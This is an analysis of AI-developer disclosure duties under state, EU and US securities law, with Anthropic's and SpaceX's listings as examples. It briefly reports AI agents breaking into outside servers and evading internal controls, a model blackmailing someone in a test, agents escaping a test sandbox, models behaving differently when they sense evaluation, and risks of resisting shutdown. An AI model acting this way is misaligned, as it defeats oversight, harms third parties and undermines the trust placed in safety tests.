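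### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, an amount that only very large training runs reach. Most of its duties fall on developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. Each of these developers must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights and whether outsiders check its work. The framework must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight.

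These large developers must update their frameworks every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes. After a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days.

When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. For models in internal use, large developers send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The state should therefore learn something about the kind of unreleased model that worried the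 employees who spoke to Axios, but the public has no right to that information.

Incident reports are confidential too. Developers usually have 15 days to file one, but if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

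SB 53 bans developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk or their own compliance. The late amendments added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. To protect trade secrets or security, companies may black out parts of the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

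Only the attorney general can sue over these duties. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies only to large developers. The late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, based on the third-quarter revenue that The Tech Portal reports, so a state lawsuit would hurt a company of that size mainly through bad publicity.

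### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline from January 2027. Developers above the same revenue threshold will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The state has already opened registration for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish an annual report.

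The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to SB 53. In both states, a developer that has published an honest framework and follows it can still release a model that critics think is too dangerous.

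The Illinois act, SB 315, is similar, but unlike the other two it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California's attorney general will probably find out that a company skipped a promised test only if an employee reports it, whereas an auditor can ask for the records. How much the audits achieve will depend on who qualifies as an auditor and how much the companies let them see. Auditors whom the companies choose and pay would also have a reason not to upset them.

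### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever their headquarters are. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

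The deadlines for these developers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself sets no fixed number of days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act but must show in some other way that it does.

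| Rules | Event | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
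| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the five-day limit had applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had to report it by 25 July 2026, ten days earlier than under California's limit. It is doubtful whether the Act covered the attack, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market and the attack partly involved a model OpenAI had never released.

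Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, so its maximum fine this year would be about $138 million. In 2027 the maximum would be at least $1 billion, because Anthropic took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

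### The White House Accord

Congress has passed no comparable law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

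A company that misses either date breaks no law. But if it falsely announced that an auditor was checking its safety controls, it could violate SB 53's ban on false statements, and a listed company could also be misleading its investors.

### The prospectus

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, which consists mostly of the prospectus. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft. The SEC's staff read such drafts and may ask the company to explain its accounts, support its claims or say more about risks. They do not assess whether the shares are a good investment or the products are safe.

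A company must make its prospectus public at least 15 days before the "road show", in which it pitches its shares to investors, as Fortune (2026) explained when SpaceX was preparing to list. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and set a price range 15 days later, on 10 November. It set the final price of $83 on 18 November, the night before trading began.

The confidential drafts also become public, so outsiders can see what changed. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* compared Anthropic's versions and found that a table of its contractual obligations was blank in the first draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing. An amendment on 2 November filled it in, showing $895.4 billion of commitments. Not every such change comes from the SEC's questions. The SEC publishes its correspondence with the company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes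 effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. The letters may show whether the staff asked about safety.

The risk factors must describe what makes the shares speculative or risky. SEC rules discourage generic warnings, and a company whose list runs past 15 pages must add a summary of no more than two pages. Wang (2026) notes in a Reuters report on SpaceX that risk factors inform investors and also shield companies from later liability, because someone who received a clear warning can hardly claim to have been deceived. A company therefore has a reason to list every danger it can think of, so a long list doesn't prove that it is being frank.

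### After the listing

Once its shares trade, a company has to keep investors informed through three kinds of report:

- The annual report (Form 10-K) contains audited accounts and a full set of risk factors. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify it. Anthropic's first is due by the end of March 2027.
- The quarterly report (Form 10-Q) contains unaudited accounts and any material changes to the risk factors. President Trump has urged the SEC to let companies report every six months instead.
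- The current report (Form 8-K) announces particular events, such as a director's departure or a change of auditor, normally within four business days.

Since December 2023, the list of events that require a current report has included cybersecurity incidents, and the four days run from when the company decides that the incident is material. The list has no entry for AI safety. The cybersecurity entry covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so a developer whose agents broke into somebody else's servers might not have to file. OpenAI's agents also got around controls on its internal network, which would make it harder to tell whether a listed company in the same position had to file.

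Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", forbids listed companies from giving material information to selected investors or analysts before everyone else. The company must publish the information at the same time if an executive discloses it deliberately, or promptly, usually within 24 hours, if the disclosure was accidental. The rule doesn't cover conversations with journalists, or with outside evaluators who have agreed to keep the information confidential. An employee who leaks without permission doesn't put the company in breach. OpenAI is not a listed company, so it can still brief its investors privately.

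### What counts as material

Most of these duties apply only to material information. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it had "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". A fact that is already widely known is therefore rarely material, even if it is alarming.

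In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. Suppose a developer worth $1.1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price, learns that a flaw might force it to withdraw its main model, which would cut the company's value by 30%. If the chance of withdrawal is 2%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.30 × $1.1 trillion, or $6.6 billion, about 0.6% of the company's value. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $66 billion, or 6%. Courts use no fixed cutoff, but the 6% figure would be much harder to dismiss as immaterial.

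Evidence can be material before it is conclusive. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had received reports that its cold remedy destroyed some users' sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected statistical significance as the test of materiality. A developer with a handful of troubling incidents probably can't ignore them just because its researchers have not proved a pattern.

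The test measures a danger by what shareholders could lose, so it gives a 1% chance of human extinction no more weight than a 1% chance of bankruptcy. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi observed that the company might also kill everyone, in which case both investments would perform the same.

### Liability for false statements

Two rules let investors sue over misleading statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, covers any statement that could affect a decision to buy or sell shares, including a blog post or an interview. It also applies to sales of private shares.

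| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | People whose shares came from the offering | People who bought or sold in reliance on the deception |
| Must they prove intent? | No | Yes, or recklessness |
| Is leaving out a required fact enough? | Yes, if it is material | No, unless it makes a statement misleading |
| What they can recover | Losses below the offer price | Losses that the deception caused |

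Section 11 is the stricter of the two. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, although it can reduce the damages by showing that the shares fell for other reasons. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they investigated properly. If Anthropic's shares fell to $50 after a serious misstatement was discovered, buyers in the offering could claim up to $33 a share. On about 980 million shares, that would be roughly $32 billion, more than 30,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

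Few cases would reach that figure. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that people suing under Section 11 must trace their shares to the registration statement they challenge. This is easy for someone who bought directly in the offering, but it can be nearly impossible for someone who bought on the open market once other shares were trading. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal.

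Congress also protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings. Anthropic will therefore have more legal protection for a prediction in its annual report than it had for the same prediction in its prospectus.

### Why silence is usually not fraud

Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to start in 2020. The limit threatened demand for one type of oil the terminals stored, but Macquarie did not discuss it in its public filings. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that Macquarie had broken SEC rules that require companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their results.

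In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such an omission is not enough. The part of the rule that Moab relied on prohibits lies and half-truths, so an investor must identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The Court gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert, which is a half-truth, whereas not telling them at all is a pure omission.

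A developer that says nothing about a worrying test result therefore usually commits no fraud under this rule. If it tells investors that its tests are going well, the same result could make that statement misleading. The decision gives companies a reason to say less about safety, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and summaries of their tests. Statements in those documents that reassure the public can also mislead investors.

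The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out information that SEC rules require, and Section 11 still covers such omissions from a prospectus.

### Warning of something that has already happened

A risk factor can be a half-truth if the event it describes as possible has already happened. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data. The company had known since 2015 that someone working for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users and broken Facebook's rules. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had presented a real event as hypothetical. Investors also sued, and in 2023 the federal appeals court for California and other western states let their main claims go ahead. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, then dismissed the case in November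 2024 without ruling on it.

The same appeals court had reached a similar conclusion about Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. Alphabet had discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network exposed users' private data. It then filed quarterly reports saying that its risk factors had not materially changed. Alphabet settled the case for $350 million in 2024.

Not all courts agree. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a federal appeals court in Ohio reasoned that risk factors warn about the future, so investors should not read them as statements about the present. But the main AI developers are based in California, where the stricter approach applies.

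### What Anthropic's prospectus contains

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its public filing to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, or about 28%. The draft that Reuters saw in September had 80 pages of risk factors out of 261, and 48 pages describing the business, according to Wang and Soni (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. However, some of the content in Anthropic's filing is unusual.

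Anthropic warns that its models could resist shutdown, blackmail people to preserve their own operation or access, or break into other organisations' systems while carrying out a user's instructions. It says the consequences could become more severe as models gain autonomy. It also warns that an incident at any developer could provoke a public backlash and new regulation that hurt Anthropic too.

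Anthropic's prospectus describes many of these risks as things that could happen, although some already have, such as Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a test and the escape of Anthropic's agents from an isolated test environment. That is probably not a legal problem, because investors could already read about both events, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. It could be a problem if the company had kept an incident secret. Five days after the listing, Axios's sources described control problems. Whether Anthropic's warnings covered them would depend on what had happened by 18 November and how much it mattered to investors, neither of which is public.

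The statements about testing are more direct. Anthropic said in the September draft that "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts creates a significant limitation" on judging safety, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In the public version, it adds that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic also uses its models to build their successors, and says the models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also says AI might advance faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard it.

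Investors learned very little about safety spending. Wang and Soni found that the draft described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and as competing with computing power and staff for limited funds. It gave no amount. Accounting rules require a company to report what it spends on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety. So the best public figure remains the 6% of research computing that Anthropic reported for one week in July.

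Anthropic also tells investors that stopping would be costly because customer use, and so revenue, depends on new models. The draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. The public version disclosed the training delay, but after reading it closely, thezvi concluded that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in and otherwise won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also found that the company claims it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI.

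He thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound normal. Existential risk appears only briefly, he writes, and "only in the passive voice". The passage that most news reports quoted attributes the danger to advanced AI systems in general, not to Claude. This is one reader's judgment, but Amodei is much blunter elsewhere, putting the chance that things go very badly at roughly 25%. No rule requires a company to give investors its chief executive's personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

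### How SpaceX's filing compares

Risk factors take up about 38 of the 277 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, or 14%, and cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. In *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of the prospectus, the first AI risks concern regulation, harmful content, electricity and the supply of chips. "AI deception" appears in a long list, next to bias and toxicity.

SpaceX is more specific about harm that has already led to official action. It says that regulators and law enforcement are investigating allegations that people used its AI products to create explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. It also says that it faces related lawsuits and has previously lost access to some markets. It admits that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry heightened risks, including exploitative imagery. Because the company chose to offer those modes, investors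 can see that it knowingly accepted the risk.

The risk section begins with a disclaimer that mentions of past events are only examples, not "a representation as to whether or not such factors have or have not occurred". The wording seems intended for lawsuits like those against Facebook and Alphabet. It might help SpaceX in court, but a judge could still find that a particular warning misled investors.

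The filing revealed financial details about xAI that a private company could have kept to itself. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion from its operations in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other long-term assets. As with Anthropic, the accounts do not show how much it spent on safety.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which speaks for shareholders, complained that SpaceX had left out the departure of most of xAI's co-founders. If SpaceX had said nothing about staff changes, this omission would probably not have been fraud under *Macquarie*. But the filing's risk factors mention "changes in personnel" in the AI business, so SpaceX is more exposed to the argument that it told a half-truth. A court would still have to decide whether the departures mattered to a reasonable investor who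 could already have read about them in the press.

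## Does a stock market listing make pressure stronger or weaker?

A listing gives an AI developer's critics new tools, but most of them work only if the company has misled its investors, so they are of little use against a danger the company has described openly. A listing also gives staff new reasons to keep quiet.

### One hidden incident at two companies

Suppose a developer tells investors that its AI agents "could" break into other companies' computers. An engineer there learns that they already did so in the spring, and that managers decided to tell nobody outside. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle a charge that it had also presented a real event to investors as hypothetical.

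To tell whether her company misled investors, an employee has to find out what it told them. If the company is listed, she can read its annual report online. If it is private, the warning to investors is in a confidential document that she has probably never seen, so she may not realise that anyone was misled.

Suppose an employee tells her manager that the company is deceiving its shareholders. At a listed company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law of 2002, protects her if she reasonably believes this. At a private company she has to rely on state law. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would cover her, because securities fraud breaks federal law.

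If the manager does nothing, the employee can write to the SEC, and it hardly matters whether the company is listed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids any employer to retaliate against someone who has reported a possible securities violation to the SEC. It also created the SEC's rewards of 10% to 30% of the penalty, so a $100 million penalty like Facebook's would bring her $10 million to $30 million.

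Neither federal law protects an employee who talks to a reporter instead. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

The reporter has a story whether or not the company is listed, but it is easier to show that a listed company misled people, because the warning is public. At a private company, the reporter would need a second leak to get it. Publication can also make a listed company's shares fall within minutes.

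A private company's shareholders are mostly investment funds, business partners and staff. They can sue over a lie that led them to buy, but each has to prove that they relied on it. Shareholders of a listed company usually don't have to. Since *Basic v. Levinson*, courts have been willing to presume that the market price reflects a company's public statements, so a few investors can sue on behalf of thousands.

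### What the two whistleblower laws add

Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of listed companies and of subsidiaries included in their accounts. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended it to people who work for a listed company's private contractors, though lower courts have often limited this to contractors, such as accountants, who are well placed to notice shareholder fraud. An employee may report to a supervisor, someone in the company with authority to investigate, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

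The law helps employees only if they report fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules. Reporting that a model is dangerous therefore doesn't qualify, but reporting that the company told investors about a safety test it never ran probably does.

Someone who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint. The court can order the company to give the person their job back and pay lost wages.

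The Supreme Court made these cases easier to win in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders had pressed him to slant his reports, and UBS then dismissed him. The Court ruled unanimously that he had to show only that his complaint had contributed to the dismissal, not that UBS had meant to punish him. Such claims can still take more than a decade. Murray lost his job in 2012 and won before a jury in 2017, but in 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial because of the judge's instructions to that jury.

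Dodd-Frank is more generous than Sarbanes-Oxley to the people it covers. They can go straight to court, usually have at least six years to do so, and can recover double their lost pay. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that it protects only people who have reported their concerns to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, had complained to senior managers but had not contacted the SEC before he lost his job, so Dodd-Frank did not cover him. He had also missed the deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee with evidence of securities fraud therefore has good reason to report it to the SEC before raising it internally, or at the same time.

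People seeking an SEC whistleblower award can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer. If they report internally first and go to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats their report as made on the date they reported internally. The largest award so far, in 2023, was nearly $279 million.

Staff at OpenAI and other private developers already have access to SEC whistleblower awards, Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation, and the SEC's ban on contracts that obstruct reporting to it. The SEC also pursues private companies. In 2018 it charged the blood-testing company Theranos with raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors, and in 2025 it charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, with claiming that AI did work that people were doing. A listing would mainly add Sarbanes-Oxley's protection for internal reports. That adds less in California, where state law already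 protects many such reports.

### What shareholders can do

A fall in the share price makes executives and staff poorer, makes it more expensive to raise money, and can lead to a lawsuit. Under a 1995 law, investors who allege fraud must give specific facts when they sue, and they normally can't demand internal documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the case. Their lawyers therefore look for former employees who will describe what happened inside, usually as unnamed witnesses. A listing thus gives well-funded lawyers a reason to seek out insiders.

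Shareholders can also put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, which gives campaigners a public occasion to question the board. Under the SEC's rules, someone with at least $25,000 of shares must have held them for a year, and someone with only $2,000 for three years. So a campaigner who bought Anthropic's shares when it listed can't file a proposal before November 2027. Most proposals are only advisory, and companies can leave some out. In November 2025 the SEC's staff said that for the following annual meeting season they would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals out.

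A shareholder proposal can fail even where no founder controls the votes. In December 2023, about 21% of the votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. That is a respectable result for a new subject, but most investors chose not to ask for more information.

### Frances Haugen's Facebook documents

The best precedent for an insider using securities law to expose a social harm is Frances Haugen, a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team. Before leaving in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and messages. That September, The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them. The stories showed, among other things, that Facebook's researchers had found Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

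Frances Haugen's lawyers sent the SEC at least eight complaints, each comparing Facebook's public statements with its internal research. This turned a social problem into a legal one, because misleading investors is illegal even when the harmful product is not. It also gave her a stronger defence for taking the documents than if she had only passed them to a newspaper. She then identified herself on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

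Facebook's shares fell by almost 5% on 4 October, but a fault had also taken its services offline for about six hours that day. In November Ohio's attorney general sued on behalf of a state pension fund, claiming that the revelations had cost investors more than $100 billion. The shares fell much further in February 2022, by 26% in a day, after the company, by then called Meta, reported weak growth and said that Apple's privacy changes would cost it about $10 billion in sales.

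Two weeks after the first story, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. The larger consequences came from governments. A group of state attorneys general began an investigation in November 2021, and more than 40 states sued Meta in October 2023. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action on Haugen's complaints. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. No one can say how much of that sum is due to Haugen, since bereaved parents, other insiders and the states' own investigators also played a part.

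Facebook also reacted by making some internal discussion groups private. In 2025 several current and former employees told Congress that, after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on sensitive subjects. Meta denied this. An AI developer could likewise respond to a similar leak by asking its researchers to write less down.

### Why staff may have more reason to keep quiet

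Anthropic's employees held an average of more than $40 million in shares when it listed. If a disclosure cut the share price by 10%, their average loss would exceed $4 million. A whistleblower would know that every colleague was losing money too, and those colleagues could be much less sympathetic than OpenAI's staff were in 2024, when the disputed exit agreements threatened everyone's savings.

Staff feel this most while they can't sell. Investment banks normally require insiders to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a time after the listing. According to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German report for investors, Anthropic's lock-up exempted up to a tenth of most employees' holdings and ends on 15 December 2026, after which holders can sell up to 303 million more shares. At the closing price on 3 December, those shares were worth about $37 billion.

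Once people have sold, the effect may reverse, because someone with a few million dollars no longer needs the job. They may also leave. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein compared companies that listed with similar ones that filed to list but withdrew. Those that listed went on to produce lower-quality patents, measured by citations, and lost many of their best inventors. If safety researchers behave like inventors, Anthropic could lose people who are willing to argue with its managers.

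Listed companies also tell staff not to discuss unpublished information, because doing so can break securities law. An employee who knows about a hidden incident cannot legally sell shares before it becomes public, or tip off a friend who then sells. But in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former insurance executive told an analyst about a huge fraud at his old company, and the analyst's clients sold their shares. The Supreme Court found no insider trading, because the executive had received nothing for the tip and wanted to expose the fraud. So insider-trading law should not stop an employee from going to the SEC or a newspaper, though a nervous employee might think it does after the company's training.

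Companies are especially careful around the time of a listing, when the SEC restricts publicity that could promote the shares. In September, while Anthropic's filing was under review, Evan Hubinger still gave his estimate of the risk of human extinction.

### Quarterly results

A listed company has to explain its results to investors every three months. In a survey of about 400 financial executives, published in 2005 by the economists John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety work at an AI developer would be easy to cut, because the accounts don't show how much the company spends on it.

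Commercial pressure of this kind existed before any listing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said the original version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could have forced the company to slow down. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Gallagher quotes the remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as evidence that companies should not write their own rules and judge whether they have followed them.

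Anthropic has yet to publish results as a listed company, so nobody knows how it will behave under this pressure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 47% higher than in the second, but growth had slowed. It plans to start the delayed training run in January, so it will be deciding whether its safeguards are good enough at about the time it prepares its first annual results.

### Anthropic's Class F share

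Shareholders' votes put little pressure on Anthropic because its seven co-founders can outvote everyone else. They control Founder LLC, which owns the only Class F share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. That percentage does not fall if Anthropic issues more stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
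| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | Generally none |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees, mostly in proportion to shares they have pledged to charity | Special matters only |

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei can't decide alone. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each another 1.6% of the votes, so if all seven agree they have about 61%. Anthropic's prospectus warns Class A buyers that they can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

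The trust limits the founders' power because it chooses most of the board, and its members are meant to be independent of the company. But thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

This arrangement can last a long time. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

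Founder control makes Anthropic harder to influence in either direction. Campaigners could persuade every outside shareholder and still lose a vote, and investors who wanted faster releases could not have stopped the November training delay. The prospectus says that decisions under this structure may conflict with investors' financial interests. Whether this makes Anthropic safer depends on the judgement of seven people and the trustees. Outsiders can reach them mainly through routes that existed before the listing, such as recruitment, the press and the law.

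### What Google, Microsoft and Meta show

Three of the main AI developers have been listed for many years. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half at Alphabet. At both companies, a proposal that the founders oppose can't pass. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, but its investors still voted down the proposal on misinformation.

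Listing has not obviously made these companies more open about safety. In the AI Safety Index of December 2025, Google and Meta got lower grades than OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time. On 12 February 2026, Google released an improved "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which more than doubled the model's score on a difficult reasoning test. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when a model becomes materially better. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson, when asked for these evaluations, pointed to those of the earlier model, then said that Google had done additional safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that the improved mode had been running on a new model.

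Investors react to AI failures that threaten a company's business. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which its chatbot, Bard, got a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The mistake suggested that Google was falling behind OpenAI. A late safety report can instead give investors the impression that a company is moving quickly.

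### How investors have treated Anthropic and SpaceX

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because the company must balance their interests against a public purpose. No such discount was visible in the price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. Including the extra shares its banks took up, it raised $93.5 billion, the most in any listing. It might have raised more without its public purpose, but nobody can test that.

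| Date (2026) | Share price | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 (offer) | Critics publish the MisAnthropic Statement |
| 19 November | $97.17 (close) | First day of trading, after opening at $111.50 |
| 24 November | $82 (before the market opened) | Wider fall in technology shares; Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models |
| 25 November | $73.85 (low) | |
| 30 November | $106.45 (close) | Anthropic announces the training delay and joins global share indexes |
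| 3 December | $121.04 (close) | News after the close that it will join the Nasdaq 100 |

The fall in the share price should not be attributed to the Axios story, although the shares reached their lowest point the day after it. They were already below the offer price before the market opened on 24 November, which *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) attributes to a wider sell-off. By 30 November they had closed higher three trading days in a row. If investors believed that many employees thought the company's best models were unsafe to release, it did not worry them for long.

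The rise of almost 16% on 30 November is harder to interpret. It added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value on the day the company announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. But the shares also joined the indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also mentions speculation about strong November sales. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so careful investors learned little from the announcement. The rise does at least show that a short, voluntary delay need not make the shares fall. Investors might react differently to a long delay that lost Anthropic its lead.

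Index funds also weaken pressure. They hold whatever is in the index, so they can't sell in protest at a company's conduct, and at Anthropic they can't outvote the founders. One estimate is that they could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June. It disclosed in its prospectus that authorities were investigating sexualised images of children made with its AI products, and investors still bought the shares. The price fell below the offer price about a month later. There is no good evidence that AI safety contributed to the fall, since many large listings lose their early gains. Elon Musk's control also leaves other SpaceX shareholders with little influence.

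So far neither company has had to admit that it hid a serious AI incident from investors. Such an admission would probably move the share price much more than a danger that the prospectus had already described.

### Investor suits and the SEC's interest

Investors are suing over AI more often, but mostly because they lost money relying on claims about its commercial prospects. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that counts securities class actions, found 15 related to AI in 2024, up from seven in 2023. Two suits filed in January 2026 concern what companies told investors rather than dangerous models. Bondholders of the software company Oracle said it had not disclosed how much more it would need to borrow for AI data centres, and shareholders of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, sued over its statements about meeting demand.

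The SEC's priorities look similar. David Woodcock, its enforcement director, told Reuters on 30 October 2026 that the agency was monitoring what AI companies disclose. He said it did not want to interfere with innovation but wanted investors to understand the risks they were taking. In *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), the law firm Gesmer Updegrove connects his remarks with worries about a bubble and about circular deals, in which a company invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on the investor's products. The firm expects future cases to go beyond earlier ones, such as the SEC's 2024 settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 in total for exaggerating their use of AI.

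An employee with evidence about safety will get more attention from the SEC if they can connect it to money, for example by showing that the company might lose a large customer over a hidden incident.

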